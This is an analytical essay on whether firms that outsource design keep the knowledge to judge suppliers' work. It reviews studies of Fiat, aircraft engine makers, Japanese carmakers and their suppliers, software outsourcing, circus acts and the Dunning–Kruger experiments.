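Early in a project, Fiat's teams gave suppliers vague and incomplete specifications. When the resulting parts did not perform well together, the suppliers had to redesign them, and Fiat had to negotiate over who would pay. This delayed launches, and Fiat had difficulty recovering the development costs of some models. Fiat also made the opposite mistake of asking for better performance than a component needed, which raised costs. One would expect both mistakes from a buyer that doesn't know which requirements matter. Control of daily work passed largely to the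 suppliers' engineers, who often became responsible for how a system performed in the car as well as for the system itself.

### Designing some cars again

Fiat came close to bankruptcy in 2004. It wanted to take back the design work it had given up, but one of its managers told the researchers that it had "no money and no time". In 2005, under a new chief executive and a new head of technology, it began choosing more carefully which systems to design, based on how much each one affected the qualities that customers valued most, such as ride comfort, and how strongly it interacted with the rest of the car.

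| | Interacts weakly with the rest of the car | Interacts strongly with the rest of the car |
|---|---|---|
| **Small effect on what customers value** | Supplier designs it to a broad specification (air conditioning) | Fiat and the supplier design it together (safety system) |
| **Large effect on what customers value** | Supplier designs it to a very detailed specification (brakes) | Fiat designs it (suspension) |

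Whether Fiat designed a component itself depended on the type of car. It always designed the suspension of the lead model in its sports car range, because buyers of sports cars care about handling, but not that of its small economical cars.

The entry for brakes is a little puzzling if judging depends on doing. Fiat left brake design to suppliers but planned to give them very detailed specifications, even though its specifications had become worse when it stopped designing. Perhaps a system that interacts weakly with the rest of the car is easier to specify from outside. Or Fiat may have hoped that engineers who designed some systems would become better at specifying others.

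Even with these priorities, Fiat had too few engineers to design all the important systems for every model. It therefore chose one model in each market segment as a "template", and its own engineers designed all of that car's key systems, working closely with suppliers. Later models in the segment, called derivatives, reused the template's solutions, sometimes scaled up or down. Fiat could then hand the development of a whole derivative to an outside engineering firm, because it had already worked out the difficult interactions on the template. For some of this work it paid suppliers specifically to teach its engineers, rather than for hours of engineering.

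Zirpoli and Becker reported in their earlier paper that the share of design and engineering that Fiat outsourced on new systems fell from 85% to about 50%, so they oversimplify a little when they say Fiat recovered without taking design work back in-house. Fiat also hired specialists in the areas where it had lost knowledge, and moved more people between its research centres and its design department.

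The researchers report that Fiat then wrote better and more detailed specifications, for derivatives as well as templates, and controlled the cost of purchased parts more effectively. They conclude that a firm has to do the work to learn, but not every time. This is much cheaper for a carmaker than the director's remark implies, because it could keep its ability to judge dashboards by designing one in every four or five.

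It is uncertain how long the lessons last between templates. The Fiat Stilo was the template for mid-sized cars for about ten years, until the Alfa Romeo Giulietta replaced it. At the invented departure rate of 8% a year, 57% of the engineers who worked on one template would have left before the next. Fiat could reduce the problem by moving engineers between segments, so that each worked on a template more often. But Becker and Zirpoli acknowledge that if technology changes quickly, the template's solutions may go out of date while Fiat is still reusing them.

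Fiat's development times fell a great deal, from 26 months to 18 or even 15 on some projects. The Bravo, for example, took 18 months, eight fewer than the Stilo. At first sight this looks like good evidence that Fiat's engineers had regained their judgement by designing cars again.

The comparison provides little evidence about that. The Bravo was a derivative of the Stilo, which Fiat launched in 2001, four years before it adopted the new system. The Bravo therefore can't have been quicker to develop because of what Fiat's engineers learned by designing the Stilo's key systems under the new system. A car that reuses another car's solutions should take less time to develop, whoever worked them out. Fiat was also replacing physical tests with computer simulation, which can save months even if the engineers' judgement stays the same. Over about ten years, it cut the number of prototypes it built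 for each new vehicle from 215 to 24.

### Other explanations for Fiat's trouble

Fiat's decline fits the view that judging depends on doing, but some of the details complicate it. Most of its cars reached their intended performance, because engineers usually found and fixed the technical problems before launch. Of the five tasks involved in judging delegated work, Fiat could apparently still reject a bad system once there was something to test. Anyone driving a prototype would notice a vibration at high speed, for example. Fiat did worse at specifying the work and following it, when it had only a supplier's drawings and promises to examine, and this led to redesigns and delays.

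One qualification is that Fiat set the intended performance itself. A team that no longer knows how good a dashboard could be may set an easy target and then reach it. The loss would then show up in customers' choices rather than in Fiat's technical records, and it would be hard to distinguish from the effects of poor styling or a high price.

Fiat as a whole had not lost the knowledge, since the component experts in its research centres could in principle have guided the suppliers. The problem may have been that these experts were in the wrong place, in which case Fiat could have solved much of it by assigning them to car projects. Becker and Zirpoli think instead that an engineer can know how an on-board computer works and still be unable to guide the supplier integrating one into a particular car, because much of the knowledge needed is tacit and specific to the project.

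If they are right, a carmaker cannot protect its judgement by keeping a small staff of experts who run experiments and follow new technology but never develop a car. The MIT Sloan Management Review article cites some indirect support from Taylor and Greve's research on comic books, which found that combining different kinds of knowledge requires deep understanding and not just exposure to information. Fiat's recovery cannot settle the matter, because the company both started designing key systems again and moved more people out of the research centres, and either change could have helped.

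Electronics is probably the most serious rival explanation. Fiat had never known much about software, so it could not have lost that knowledge by outsourcing. Even a carmaker that designed everything itself in the 1990s would have struggled to write specifications for systems it had only begun to understand. Becker and Zirpoli agree that electronics made Fiat's problems worse, but they argue that outsourcing took away its chance to learn the new technology as it arrived. Takeishi's finding that component-specific knowledge matters particularly when a technology is new supports their argument. Fiat therefore lacked some knowledge because it had never acquired it, although the effect on its specifications would be the same as if it had lost it.

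Fiat's finances are also hard to separate from its engineering. A company that is running out of money may lose its best engineers and rush its specifications, whether or not it outsources design. Late and expensive projects would then make its finances worse. Becker and Zirpoli call the roots of Fiat's problems complex, and say that outsourcing caused its performance problems "at least to some degree".

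Their two papers also disagree about whether Fiat outsourced suspensions. The earlier one lists them among the systems that Fiat outsourced completely, while the later one lists them among the few it kept, along with engines, chassis and metal sheets. This matters because suspension is the later paper's example of a system that Fiat decided to design itself. If Fiat had been designing suspensions all along, it had no lost knowledge of them to recover, and its experience with dashboards is the better test.

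Finally, nobody measured judgement at Fiat directly, which would have meant comparing its engineers' hit and false-alarm rates before and after the outsourcing. Becker and Zirpoli inferred the decline from what people told them and from the cost and length of projects. They interviewed Fiat's managers both during and after the years of heavy outsourcing, but the managers' most quotable criticisms date from 2006 and 2007, when everyone knew how the policy had turned out.

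### Banks that bought their Internet technology

Comparing many firms can partly overcome the problem that Fiat had so many troubles at once. Weigelt (2009), in *The impact of outsourcing new technologies on integrative capabilities and performance*, used survey and archival data on how banks adopted the Internet. She found that outsourcing hurt their performance, though less so at banks that had experience with an earlier related technology.

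Weigelt's explanation is close to Becker and Zirpoli's. She argues that a bank that relies heavily on outsiders learns less by doing and applies less tacit knowledge. This weakens its "integrative capabilities", her term for its ability to use a new technology, fit it into existing processes and build on it. The result for experienced banks fits the idea that absorptive capacity matters, since a bank that had already run some electronic services would presumably know better what to ask a supplier of online banking.

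The same pattern could have other causes. Banks with weak technical staff may be more likely to outsource, and might have done badly even if they had built everything themselves. Experienced banks may also be better managed. And a bank's performance is only an indirect measure of its ability to judge. A bank might recognise that its supplier's website was poor and still lack the people to connect a better one to its accounts.

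The banks, unlike Fiat, were also new to the technology, so Weigelt's findings are more relevant to a firm that has never done the work than to one that used to do it well. The findings still make it less likely that Fiat's difficulties were unique to one badly run carmaker.

### Luxury cars over the life of a model

If outsourcing damages a carmaker's judgement, one might expect its outsourced systems to be worse than those it makes itself. Novak and Stern (2007), in *How Does Outsourcing Affect Performance Dynamics?*, compared the two using 19 major redesigns of luxury cars by European, American and Japanese companies. For seven systems in each car, including the brakes, engine and seats, they calculated the share of components that the carmaker produced in-house, which averaged 51%. They also collected 112 observations of how the American magazine Consumer Reports rated the systems, from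 1 to 5, over the first four years after each redesign.

In the first year, the more heavily outsourced half of the systems were rated better, averaging 3.59 against 3.07 for the rest. By the fourth year the difference had mostly disappeared, because the systems made largely in-house had improved and the others had hardly changed. After adjusting for other factors, Novak and Stern estimated that a system made entirely in-house would improve about 0.45 to 0.92 points more than one that was entirely outsourced, depending on the statistical method. They found no systematic relationship between outsourcing and the average rating over the whole four years.

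Outsourced systems had better first-year ratings than systems made in-house, which does not fit well with the view that judging depends on doing. If carmakers that don't make brakes write poor specifications for them and choose poor suppliers, outsourced brakes should start out worse. Novak and Stern attribute the better start to carmakers' ability to choose among the best suppliers in the world and tie payment to detailed technical targets. Consistent with this, the initial disadvantage of making a system in-house was more than three times as large when a globally innovative supplier was available. These buyers seem to have been good enough at specifying systems and choosing suppliers.

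They may also have been in a much better position than Fiat. On average they made about half of the components themselves, and a carmaker that outsources the brakes on one model may still employ the people who designed them for the previous one. An advocate of learning by doing would expect such a buyer to choose well at first but run into trouble several models later.

The improvement of the in-house systems is easier to reconcile with learning by doing. A carmaker's own engineers hear what is wrong with their brakes, work out why, and use what they learn in the next year's car. Japanese companies, which had only recently started making luxury cars and so had the most to learn, improved more than twice as much from in-house production as the others did. Carmakers that already owned plants for making a system had no initial disadvantage from making it themselves, but the evidence that they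 improved later was weak, perhaps because they had already learned most of what there was to learn.

But suppliers may also have failed to improve their systems because they had no reason to. By the time a car goes on sale, its suppliers have usually met the terms of their contracts and moved their engineers to other projects. A carmaker can order its own staff to fix a fault, but it has to persuade or pay a supplier. Novak and Stern treat incentives and learning as two causes that work in the same direction, and their data do not fully separate the two.

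They are cautious about their results because the dataset is small and carmakers chose which systems to outsource. They tried to correct for that choice statistically, but some findings became less robust when they compared systems only within the same company. Four years is also a short time to detect a loss of knowledge that may take several generations of cars to appear. The magazine rated the brakes and seats, which is only indirect evidence of how well the people who bought them could judge them. If a carmaker's outsourced brakes still squeal in the fourth year, it may not understand the fault, or it may have understood it in the first week but been unable to get the supplier's engineers back.

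## Knowledge of the whole product and knowledge of its parts

Both views accept that somebody at the carmaker must understand how the car fits together, but they disagree about whether that is enough. Sanchez and Mahoney would have the buyer learn about the whole and leave the parts to suppliers, and Fiat tried to run its projects that way. Suppose the carmaker's engineers know exactly where the ducts, wiring and airbags meet the body, but little about moulding a panel or lighting a display. They have architectural knowledge of the dashboard but hardly any component-specific knowledge. It is not obvious whether they can judge what the supplier sends them.

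### Knowing more than the firm makes

Some researchers who studied aircraft engines take a position between the two views. They think a firm can safely stop designing and making a part, but only if it still understands in depth how the part works. Prencipe (2000), in *Breadth and Depth of Technological Capabilities in Complex Product Systems*, argues that engine makers need this knowledge to "specify, assess, test and integrate" the components they buy.

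Architectural knowledge alone might not be enough to judge a part such as a dashboard display. An engineer with architectural knowledge knows that the display sits above a heating duct and must not touch it. If she also knows that this type of display fades when it gets hot, she will put a temperature limit in the specification, ask the supplier how it tested for heat, and run the heater during her own trials. If she doesn't know this, she may approve a display that fits but becomes unreadable when the heater is on.

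Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, give two reasons why firms need to know more than they make. The first is that the technologies in a product develop at different speeds. Brusoni and Prencipe (2001), in *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks*, give the example of laptops at the time. Processors had improved enormously but batteries had not, so a very powerful laptop could barely stay on for a transatlantic flight. When one technology improves faster than another, somebody has to rebalance the design, which takes some knowledge of what each technology can do and how it is developing. The second reason is that parts affect each other in ways nobody predicted. The supplier of one part cannot be expected to find these effects, because it sees only its own part.

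This position requires less of the firm than the view that judging depends on doing. The best example in its favour is an engine maker that Prencipe (2004), in *Change, Coordination, and Capabilities*, calls Company C. It had always bought its engine control systems from suppliers. When these systems changed from hydraulic and mechanical parts to digital electronics, Company C was slower than its rivals to notice the change and had trouble fitting the new systems to its engines. It then built its own knowledge of digital electronics, partly through long research partnerships with universities, and eventually caught up. It took out patents on how a control system's parts are arranged, and on what individual units do and how they are built. According to Prencipe, it did all this without designing or manufacturing any of the system's components.

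If that is right, a firm can gain component-specific knowledge without the practice that Zirpoli and Becker think necessary. But Company C did much work that resembles practice. Research that leads to patents is a way of learning by doing, even if nobody sells the result. Prencipe also reports that the engine manufacturer wrote the core software that governs the engine and left suppliers to write the software that checks signals and detects faults. Engine makers only set the requirements for some engines, but took on most of the development of later ones to keep their ability to integrate the system. Fiat did something similar when it designed one car in each segment itself.

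Patents are also an indirect sign of judgement. Company C's patents show that its engineers understood control systems well enough to invent things, but not how many poor designs they caught. Comparing buyers who know different amounts about the same part helps show whether knowledge of a part improves what a buyer gets.

### Forty-five projects

To make that comparison, Takeishi asked nine Japanese suppliers in 1997 to describe recent projects in which they had done the detailed engineering of a component for a carmaker's new vehicle. Each supplier chose one project for each of its major customers, 45 in all. The components came from engines, brakes, chassis, bodies and electrical systems. On average the suppliers had made about three-quarters of the detailed drawings, so the carmakers really had delegated design work.

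For each project, the engineer who knew it best rated the customer's engineers on the eighteen kinds of knowledge mentioned earlier, fifteen of them component-specific and three architectural. On a scale from 1 to 5, 1 meant that the customer's engineers knew much less than the supplier's people, 3 about the same, and 5 much more.

The same engineer rated the finished design on thirteen qualities. For each, the engineer gave one score from 1 to 5 for satisfaction and another from 1 to 6 for how the design compared with rival products. Takeishi averaged these scores into a single measure of design quality.

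Because suppliers differ in skill and some people give generous marks, Takeishi took scores relative to each supplier's own average. If a brake supplier gives its five customers an average of 3.0 for knowledge and one of them gets 3.6, that customer's score becomes +0.6. Takeishi treated design quality the same way, so he was in effect testing whether a supplier does better work for the customers it considers more knowledgeable. This is much fairer than comparing brakes with seats, or a good supplier with a bad one.

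He also adjusted for other things that might affect quality: how often the two firms visited each other, how well they solved problems together early in the project, how much of the supplier's business came from that customer, whether the customer owned shares in the supplier, how much the supplier used computers in design, and whether the project involved new technology.

Across all 45 projects, one extra point of knowledge was associated with about 0.30 points more design quality. When Takeishi separated the two kinds of knowledge, the figure was 0.17 for architectural knowledge and 0.12 for component-specific knowledge, and only the first was statistically significant. He concludes that architectural knowledge matters more because the supplier already brings knowledge of the component. A supplier's sales manager similarly told him that a component sometimes turned out better for one carmaker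 than for another, partly because carmakers differed in how well they knew how to coordinate components, which was not the suppliers' expertise.

The explanation is sensible, but the numbers support it only weakly. The two figures differ by about 0.06, and each has a standard error (a measure of how far chance might have moved it) of between 0.08 and 0.10. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that a carmaker can neglect component-specific knowledge.

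### What new technology changes

A larger difference appeared when Takeishi allowed knowledge to matter more in some projects than in others. He counted a project as new technology if the supplier called the design or the manufacturing process technologically new to the company. Leaving out the other factors, his equation is

*Q* = 0.132 × *K* − 0.315 × *N* + 1.274 × *N* × *K*,

where *Q* is design quality, *K* is the customer's knowledge, and *N* is 1 for a project with new technology and 0 for a regular one. In a regular project, the terms with *N* disappear, and one more point of knowledge goes with 0.13 points more quality. With new technology, the figure is 0.132 + 1.274, or about 1.41.

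A separate version of the calculation gives a figure for each kind of knowledge.

| Gain in design quality from one more point of | Regular project | New technology |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of knowledge | 0.13 | 1.41 |
| Component-specific knowledge alone | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Architectural knowledge alone | 0.09 | 0.67 |

None of the figures for regular projects is statistically distinguishable from zero. For both kinds of knowledge together, the plausible range runs from a small loss to a gain of about 0.4. In projects with new technology, the gain is large for a measure that ranges only from 1 to 5.5. The two kinds of knowledge count about equally in these projects, so a carmaker with excellent architectural knowledge and poor component-specific knowledge would miss roughly half of the possible gain.

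A carmaker can also use the equation to decide whether to try new technology at all. The difference in quality between a new-technology project and a regular one is 1.274 × *K* − 0.315. For a carmaker of average knowledge, *K* is zero, and new technology lowers quality by about 0.3 points. Quality rises by about 0.3 points if the carmaker's knowledge is half a point above average, and falls by almost a full point if it is half a point below. The break-even point is about a quarter of a point above average.

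If the carmaker that Takeishi calls Automaker X knew less than its rivals, it may have been wise to wait, since on these figures it would have got a worse component by adopting new technology early. The sales manager who complained that the carmaker could not evaluate his component seems to have regarded its lateness as a failure.

Takeishi explains that component-specific knowledge is important in these projects because the supplier has not yet mastered the technology either, so the two firms have to solve problems that neither has seen before. The carmaker can rely on the supplier to know the component when the technology is established, but may have nobody to rely on when it is new. Drawing on interviews, he adds that suppliers also needed more architectural knowledge in such projects. Once a project is over, the new knowledge becomes part of a physical component that competitors can take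 apart, and the shared supplier passes some of it on. The carmaker's advantage then fades until the next new technology arrives.

### How far to trust the numbers

Takeishi published the study in 2002 as *Knowledge Partitioning in the Interfirm Division of Labor*, with the same conclusions about regular and new-technology projects. The coefficients above come from his July 1999 draft and are not reliable to the second decimal place. In that draft, the extra effect of component-specific knowledge under new technology was 50% larger than that of architectural knowledge, after adjusting for how widely each varied. In his March 2001 revision, which centred the scores slightly differently, it was 100% larger.

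He also says he centred every variable on the supplier's average. If that included the marker for new technology, the figures of 0.13 and 1.41 would both be somewhat too high for a supplier with a mix of new and regular projects. The gap of 1.27 between them would stay the same, and so would the break-even point.

Forty-five projects is a small sample for an equation with eight explanatory terms, and probably only a minority of the projects involved new technology. The plausible range for the gap runs from about 0.3 to 2.3, so the gap could be small or very large. Takeishi also did not draw the projects at random. He notes that suppliers may have picked their best work, or projects they remembered well.

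One person at the supplier rated both the customer's knowledge and the design, and an engineer who enjoyed a project may have rated both highly. Takeishi promised confidentiality and had a senior person at each supplier look for strange answers, which helps with careless ratings but less with ratings raised by fondness for a customer. The causation could also run the other way, since a project that goes well gives the carmaker's engineers more chances to learn. But it isn't clear why either problem would be so much worse in projects with new technology.

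The weak result for regular projects may also be misleading because Takeishi adjusted for a score measuring early joint problem-solving. Many of the 18 statements behind that score describe good judging, such as whether the carmaker's first requirements were clear and took account of neighbouring parts. If knowledgeable engineers write clearer requirements, some of the benefit of their knowledge is counted in that score instead of in the figure for knowledge. The score had a significant effect in every version of the calculation, at 0.38 per point in the one that gives the 0.13. So careful specification and monitoring do seem to improve ordinary components, although the study doesn't show how much knowledge they require.

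All the carmakers in the sample had also worked with these suppliers for more than ten years. Perhaps none had lost as much knowledge as Fiat. Differences between fairly competent customers might matter little in regular projects, while the difference between a competent customer and an ignorant one matters a great deal.

More fundamentally, design quality is not the same as accuracy of judgement, because a knowledgeable customer might get a better component either by rejecting poor proposals or by helping the supplier solve problems. Takeishi explains the new-technology result mostly by joint problem-solving, which is closer to sharing the work than to judging it. Nobody gave these carmakers a mixture of sound and flawed designs and counted how many flawed ones they caught and how many sound ones they wrongly rejected.

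### Clients who control software projects

*Does peripheral knowledge complement control?* (Tiwana and Keil, 2007), a study of software, comes closer to addressing judgment itself. Tiwana and Keil begin by asking why some firms keep investing in research on work they have completely outsourced. A common explanation is that a client needs technical knowledge to control its supplier, but according to Tiwana and Keil nobody had tested this. They call the client's knowledge of the outsourced work "peripheral" because it lies outside the client's main business. For a bank that outsources its software development, this would include knowing how to build software. Peripheral knowledge corresponds more closely to component-specific than to architectural knowledge.

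Tiwana and Keil used data on 59 alliances in which firms outsourced software services to test whether technical knowledge made two ways of controlling a supplier more effective. Under outcome control, the client sets targets for the result and holds the supplier to them. Under process control, the client tells the supplier what methods and procedures to follow. Technical knowledge made outcome control more effective, but not process control.

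Knowledge of programming matters even under outcome control, where the client judges the result and not how the work was done, because somebody has to decide which outcomes to demand. A client who knows little about software may ask for a page that loads quickly and forget to ask how it behaves when ten thousand people use it at once, or how hard it will be to change next year. A knowledgeable client is more likely to set targets that capture what it needs, and to recognise when a supplier has technically met a target without meeting the need behind it. This is a problem for the view that judging takes less knowledge than doing, because that view is most persuasive when the buyer can look only at the result, as a layperson checks that a website works.

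The result for process control is harder to explain. Perhaps a client can enforce procedures, such as weekly reports and a fixed sequence of tests, without understanding the software well. Or perhaps knowledgeable clients interfere too much. Either way, knowledge can still help a client follow the work, because a knowledgeable client can question the supplier's engineers and recognise a poor answer without dictating their methods.

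The sample of fifty-nine alliances is small. Firms also choose how to control their suppliers, so the clients who used outcome control may have been those who expected it to work well. Tiwana and Keil, like Takeishi, did not count the flawed work that clients accepted. But their result, from a different industry, also suggests that knowing about the delegated work itself is useful to a client who does none of it.

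### How architectural knowledge goes stale

The argument so far has been that component-specific knowledge adds to architectural knowledge. A stronger argument is that architectural knowledge may not last without it.

Suppose a dashboard engineer knows from experience how much space to leave behind a set of mechanical dials, and the carmaker then replaces the dials with a large touchscreen. The touchscreen fits the same opening and uses the same fixings, but it gives off heat, reflects light at a different angle and needs a computer nearby. Some of what the engineer learned from the dials is now wrong, and she has to know something about touchscreens to work out which parts.

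Henderson and Clark's fan maker had a similar problem when a competitor rearranged familiar parts, and so did Fiat when electronics linked its engines to their exhausts. Prencipe's case of the external gearbox of an aircraft engine, which drives equipment such as pumps, is even more instructive because the parts changed little. The gearbox had relied on the same technologies for about twenty years, and engineers understood its interface with the engine well. Engine makers concentrated on the gearbox's architecture and left the detailed design and manufacture to expert suppliers. Under such stable conditions, architectural knowledge should have been enough, if it ever is.

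In the 1990s, three engine makers developed much more powerful engines for the Boeing 777. Company A partnered with a gearbox supplier, and the two firms' development teams sat together. Company B used a supplier belonging to its own industrial group. Company C bought its gearbox under an ordinary contract. Company B's engine performed well, but the gearboxes of Companies A and C developed faults in airline service in 1997. In one case, bearings seized for lack of lubrication and airlines had to ground their aircraft. In the other, detectors found debris from the bearings, and the engine maker redesigned the gearbox.

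Prencipe blames the size of the new engines. Scaling up created effects that neither the engine makers nor their suppliers could manage while each worked only on its usual side of the interface. Companies A and C had drastically reduced their involvement in gearbox development and had not invested in keeping the knowledge needed to integrate gearboxes. Company C's technical director said, "We kept outsourcing gearboxes, and we have lost the ability to integrate them!"

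Three engines are a small sample, and any firm can have a lubrication fault. Company B may have been lucky, or it may have benefited from having a supplier in the same group with no reason to hide problems. Still, the case is evidence against relying on two common safeguards. Sitting next to the supplier's engineers did not protect Company A, and acceptance testing did not protect either firm, since the faults came to light only after the engines had entered service. Fiat's engineers, by contrast, usually found their faults before launch.

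The gearbox suppliers were experts and did not foresee the trouble either, so a defender of delegation could say that an engine maker with more gearbox knowledge would also have missed it. Prencipe answers that somebody has to understand both the engine and the gearbox well enough to ask how a much larger engine would affect the gearbox. Company C knew the engine and its supplier knew the gearbox, so each could reasonably have thought the other was responsible for asking.

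A case from the hard disk drive industry turned out better. Drive makers relied heavily on outside suppliers once the parts had become standard. A new kind of reading head then made the parts depend closely on each other again. Research by Chesbrough and Kusunoki, which Brusoni and Prencipe cite, found that Fujitsu managed the change best. Fujitsu had outsourced components like the other makers, but its laboratories had kept working on materials and component technology as well as on the whole drive.

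These cases suggest that a firm cannot easily keep one kind of knowledge and let the other go. Takeishi thinks this is why carmakers in the 1999 supplier survey also had less architectural knowledge where suppliers did more of the design. He argues that in a product as integral as a car, some knowledge of how parts work together comes with knowledge of the parts.

### Keeping knowledge of parts that others design

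A firm that accepts this argument still needs a way to learn about components it doesn't design. Toyota long depended on its affiliated supplier Denso for knowledge of electronics. Takeishi reports that as electronics became more important, Toyota began developing some electronic systems itself to regain that knowledge, while still buying from Denso and others.

The carmakers in Takeishi's study differed widely in knowledge even when they bought from the same supplier. Moving engineers between components gives them architectural knowledge, but they then spend less time on each component. One carmaker scored higher than the others on both architectural and component knowledge. It promoted engineers to manager only if they had moved between components, but it usually moved them within one division, such as from one part of the chassis to another, and seldom from chassis to engines. Engineers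 who wanted to spend their careers on one component could do so on a separate promotion track. The firm also had them write down what they had learned, ran training classes on individual components, and rewarded them mainly for advancing component technology.

At another carmaker, Takeishi asked how engineers learned about a component after moving to it, and was told, "They learn from suppliers." He doubts that engineers can learn enough this way to evaluate those same suppliers. Collins and Evans might be less worried if the engineers talked to several suppliers who disagreed.

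Takeishi calls his evidence on these methods somewhat anecdotal because it depends heavily on one successful firm. He also admits that it does not fully explain how an engineer learns about a component without designing it. His interviewees mentioned asking suppliers more questions, solving problems with them, and "shadow engineering", in which the carmaker's engineers do some of the design work alongside the supplier. Shadow engineering still involves a small amount of design work, so it is compatible with the view that people learn to judge work by doing it.

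### When architectural knowledge is enough

Brusoni and Prencipe suggest that a firm look at how predictably the parts affect each other and how fast the technology of the parts is changing. Where interactions are predictable and technology is stable, as with a trolley, a buyer can choose parts from a catalogue and put them together, knowing little more than the interfaces. A carmaker buying an ordinary radio is in much the same position.

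When a product meets neither condition, they expect firms to do most of the work in-house or to tie suppliers very closely to themselves, as with mobile phone systems around 2000. Products that meet only one condition fall in between. Car technology was fairly stable, in their view, but engineers did not fully understand how the body, chassis, engine and drive-train combine to produce noise and vibration at different speeds. Four suppliers could each deliver a good part, and the assembled car could still be unpleasant to drive. Carmakers therefore had to keep knowledge of parts they had completely outsourced. Pharmaceutical companies needed such knowledge for a different reason. Biotechnology was changing so quickly that they had to follow many specialised fields to know which small firms to work with.

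Carmakers have behaved as if interactions between parts matter. In *Determinants of Firm Boundaries*, Nagaoka, Takeishi and Noro (2007) studied how seven Japanese carmakers obtained 54 components between 1984 and 2002. The more a component depended on others, the more likely a carmaker was to make it in-house. But Nagaoka and colleagues attribute this to the cost of writing and enforcing contracts, which might lead a firm to make such a part itself even if it could judge a supplier's version.

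Some researchers think architectural knowledge alone is enough in even fewer cases. In *Unpacking the Black Box of Modularity* (2001), Brusoni and Prencipe argue that a firm coordinating suppliers needs knowledge of more technologies than it uses in-house, even when the product is modular, because fixed interfaces do not coordinate the suppliers by themselves. This seems too demanding for trolleys and radios, but it fits the gearbox. The gearbox was as modular as an engine part can be, but became less so when somebody built a bigger engine.

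A carmaker can also limit itself to designs for which architectural knowledge is enough. Takeishi points out that a firm may let its rivals lead in component technology, buy proven designs, and spend the savings on something else. It would still need to talk often with its suppliers and solve problems with them early. This is probably reasonable for a dashboard with familiar dials in a familiar body. But Companies A and C had also bought a part that everyone had understood for twenty years. The risk is that the carmaker changes something else, such as the shape of the windscreen or the heat from behind the panel, and still treats the dashboard as familiar.

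## Whether practitioners judge better, and how fast judgement fades

The case for keeping some design work in-house assumes that people who do a job judge it better than people who only manage or watch it, and that anyone who stops doing the job soon judges it worse. Either assumption could be true without the other. If designers are the best judges of dashboards and stay that way after they stop designing, a carmaker can rely on its former designers until they retire. If managers judge dashboards just as well as designers do, it hardly matters how quickly a former designer's judgement fades.

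### Who can spot a good circus act

In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) compared creators and managers by asking 339 circus professionals to forecast how well new acts would do with audiences. He then checked the forecasts against the acts' popularity with more than 13,000 audience members (Roberto, 2016, *Who Judges Creative Ideas Well... and Who Doesn't*).

Creators of circus acts predicted the success of other people's acts better than managers did. They judged their own acts poorly and tended to overrate them, according to CU Management. The managers did no better than a panel of people with no circus background, according to Government Executive's *The Best Judge of An Employee's Ideas Isn’t a Boss, but Coworkers* (2016).

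If what holds for circus acts also holds for dashboards, the supplier's designers know a lot about dashboards but will probably overrate the one they have just designed. A designer who had no part in it would be a better judge, perhaps one from a rival supplier or from the carmaker's own staff, if the carmaker still employs any designers.

The managers' poor showing against ordinary observers is weaker evidence against their judgement than it seems. An act succeeds if the public enjoys it, and ordinary observers are members of the public who can go by their own reactions. Ordinary drivers can judge a dashboard's looks the same way. But they can't judge that way whether a bracket will crack in its sixth winter, and an experienced manager might well be better at judging a hidden quality like that.

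The result is still some evidence against Collins and Evans's view that people can learn to judge a craft by talking to its practitioners for long enough, since circus managers presumably talk to performers all the time. But perhaps they talk mostly about budgets and schedules, as Fiat's engineers did with their suppliers.

Much of the creators' advantage came from novel acts. According to CU Management, creators were better at seeing value in unconventional performances. Takeishi similarly found that a customer's knowledge made far more difference to the quality of car parts in projects with new technology. This makes sense, because a manager who has watched a hundred trapeze acts can compare the next one with those, but has little to go on when an act is unlike any of them. People also tend to play safe under uncertainty. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge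 of a Good Idea* describes experiments by Jennifer Mueller and colleagues in which a hidden bias against creativity made it harder for people to recognise a creative idea. A buyer with that bias would often wrongly reject the designs that might put it ahead of its competitors.

INSEAD Knowledge explains the difference between creators and managers by how they think. Creators practise divergent thinking, generating many possible solutions, while managers mostly practise convergent thinking, picking the correct answer to a standard problem. On this account, creators judge new work well because they are used to asking what else an idea could become.

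Berg does not think that accumulated knowledge gives creators their edge. According to the Association for Psychological Science, he concludes that people who gain knowledge in their field will probably get worse at forecasting the success of new ideas, or at best stay the same. If that holds for engineering, a carmaker may get better advice on a radical dashboard from someone who designs a little every year than from a veteran who stopped designing long ago. Berg suggested to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) that firms avoid completely separating creators from managers.

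The circus creators and managers in Berg's field study may differ in many ways besides their jobs. For example, imaginative people may both become creators and judge novelty well. Berg also ran a laboratory experiment, which can help with that problem. However, he was studying popularity, and a dashboard has to do much more than please people.

### Whether doing and recognising are the same skill

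Practitioners may judge well for a simpler reason. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argue that the skills that make a person competent are "often the very same skills necessary to evaluate competence", in themselves or in anyone else. In their example, people need the same knowledge of grammar to write a correct sentence and to notice an incorrect one, so somebody who lacks it will make mistakes and fail to see them.

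In Kruger and Dunning's first experiment, 65 Cornell University students rated 30 jokes for funniness. The researchers scored each student by how closely the ratings matched those of seven professional comedians, after dropping an eighth whose ratings did not agree with the others'. The students then estimated how their ability to recognise what is funny compared with that of other Cornell students. The lowest-scoring quarter ranked at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th.

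The students in this experiment were scored on how well they judged jokes, and nobody wrote any. The experiment shows that poor judges of jokes overrate their judgement, but it cannot show whether people need to write jokes to judge them.

Critics also raise the statistical objection of regression to the mean, as Kruger and Dunning do themselves. When two measurements agree only loosely, people with an extreme score on one usually have a less extreme score on the other. The students' self-ratings correlated at only 0.39 with their real ranks, so the worst students were bound to rate themselves closer to the middle than they really were. Students near the bottom also have little room to underrate themselves.

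Kruger and Dunning reply that regression alone would make the best students underrate themselves about as much as the worst overrate themselves, and the errors at the top were much smaller. The reply is weaker than it sounds, because students in general overrated themselves, putting their ability at the 66th percentile on average when the true average has to be the 50th. From the published statistics, one can work out that self-ratings rose by about a quarter of a point for each point of real rank, or roughly

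self-rating = 66 + 0.25 × (real rank − 50).

For a student at the 12th percentile, this gives a self-estimate of about 57, almost exactly what the bottom quarter reported. For a student at the 88th, the middle of the top quarter, it gives about 75. So the weak student's estimate is about 45 points too high and the strong student's about 13 points too low. A general tendency to overrate oneself, plus regression, is enough to produce these uneven errors, even if the worst students are not especially bad at judging themselves. The students as a group still had only a faint idea of their rank.

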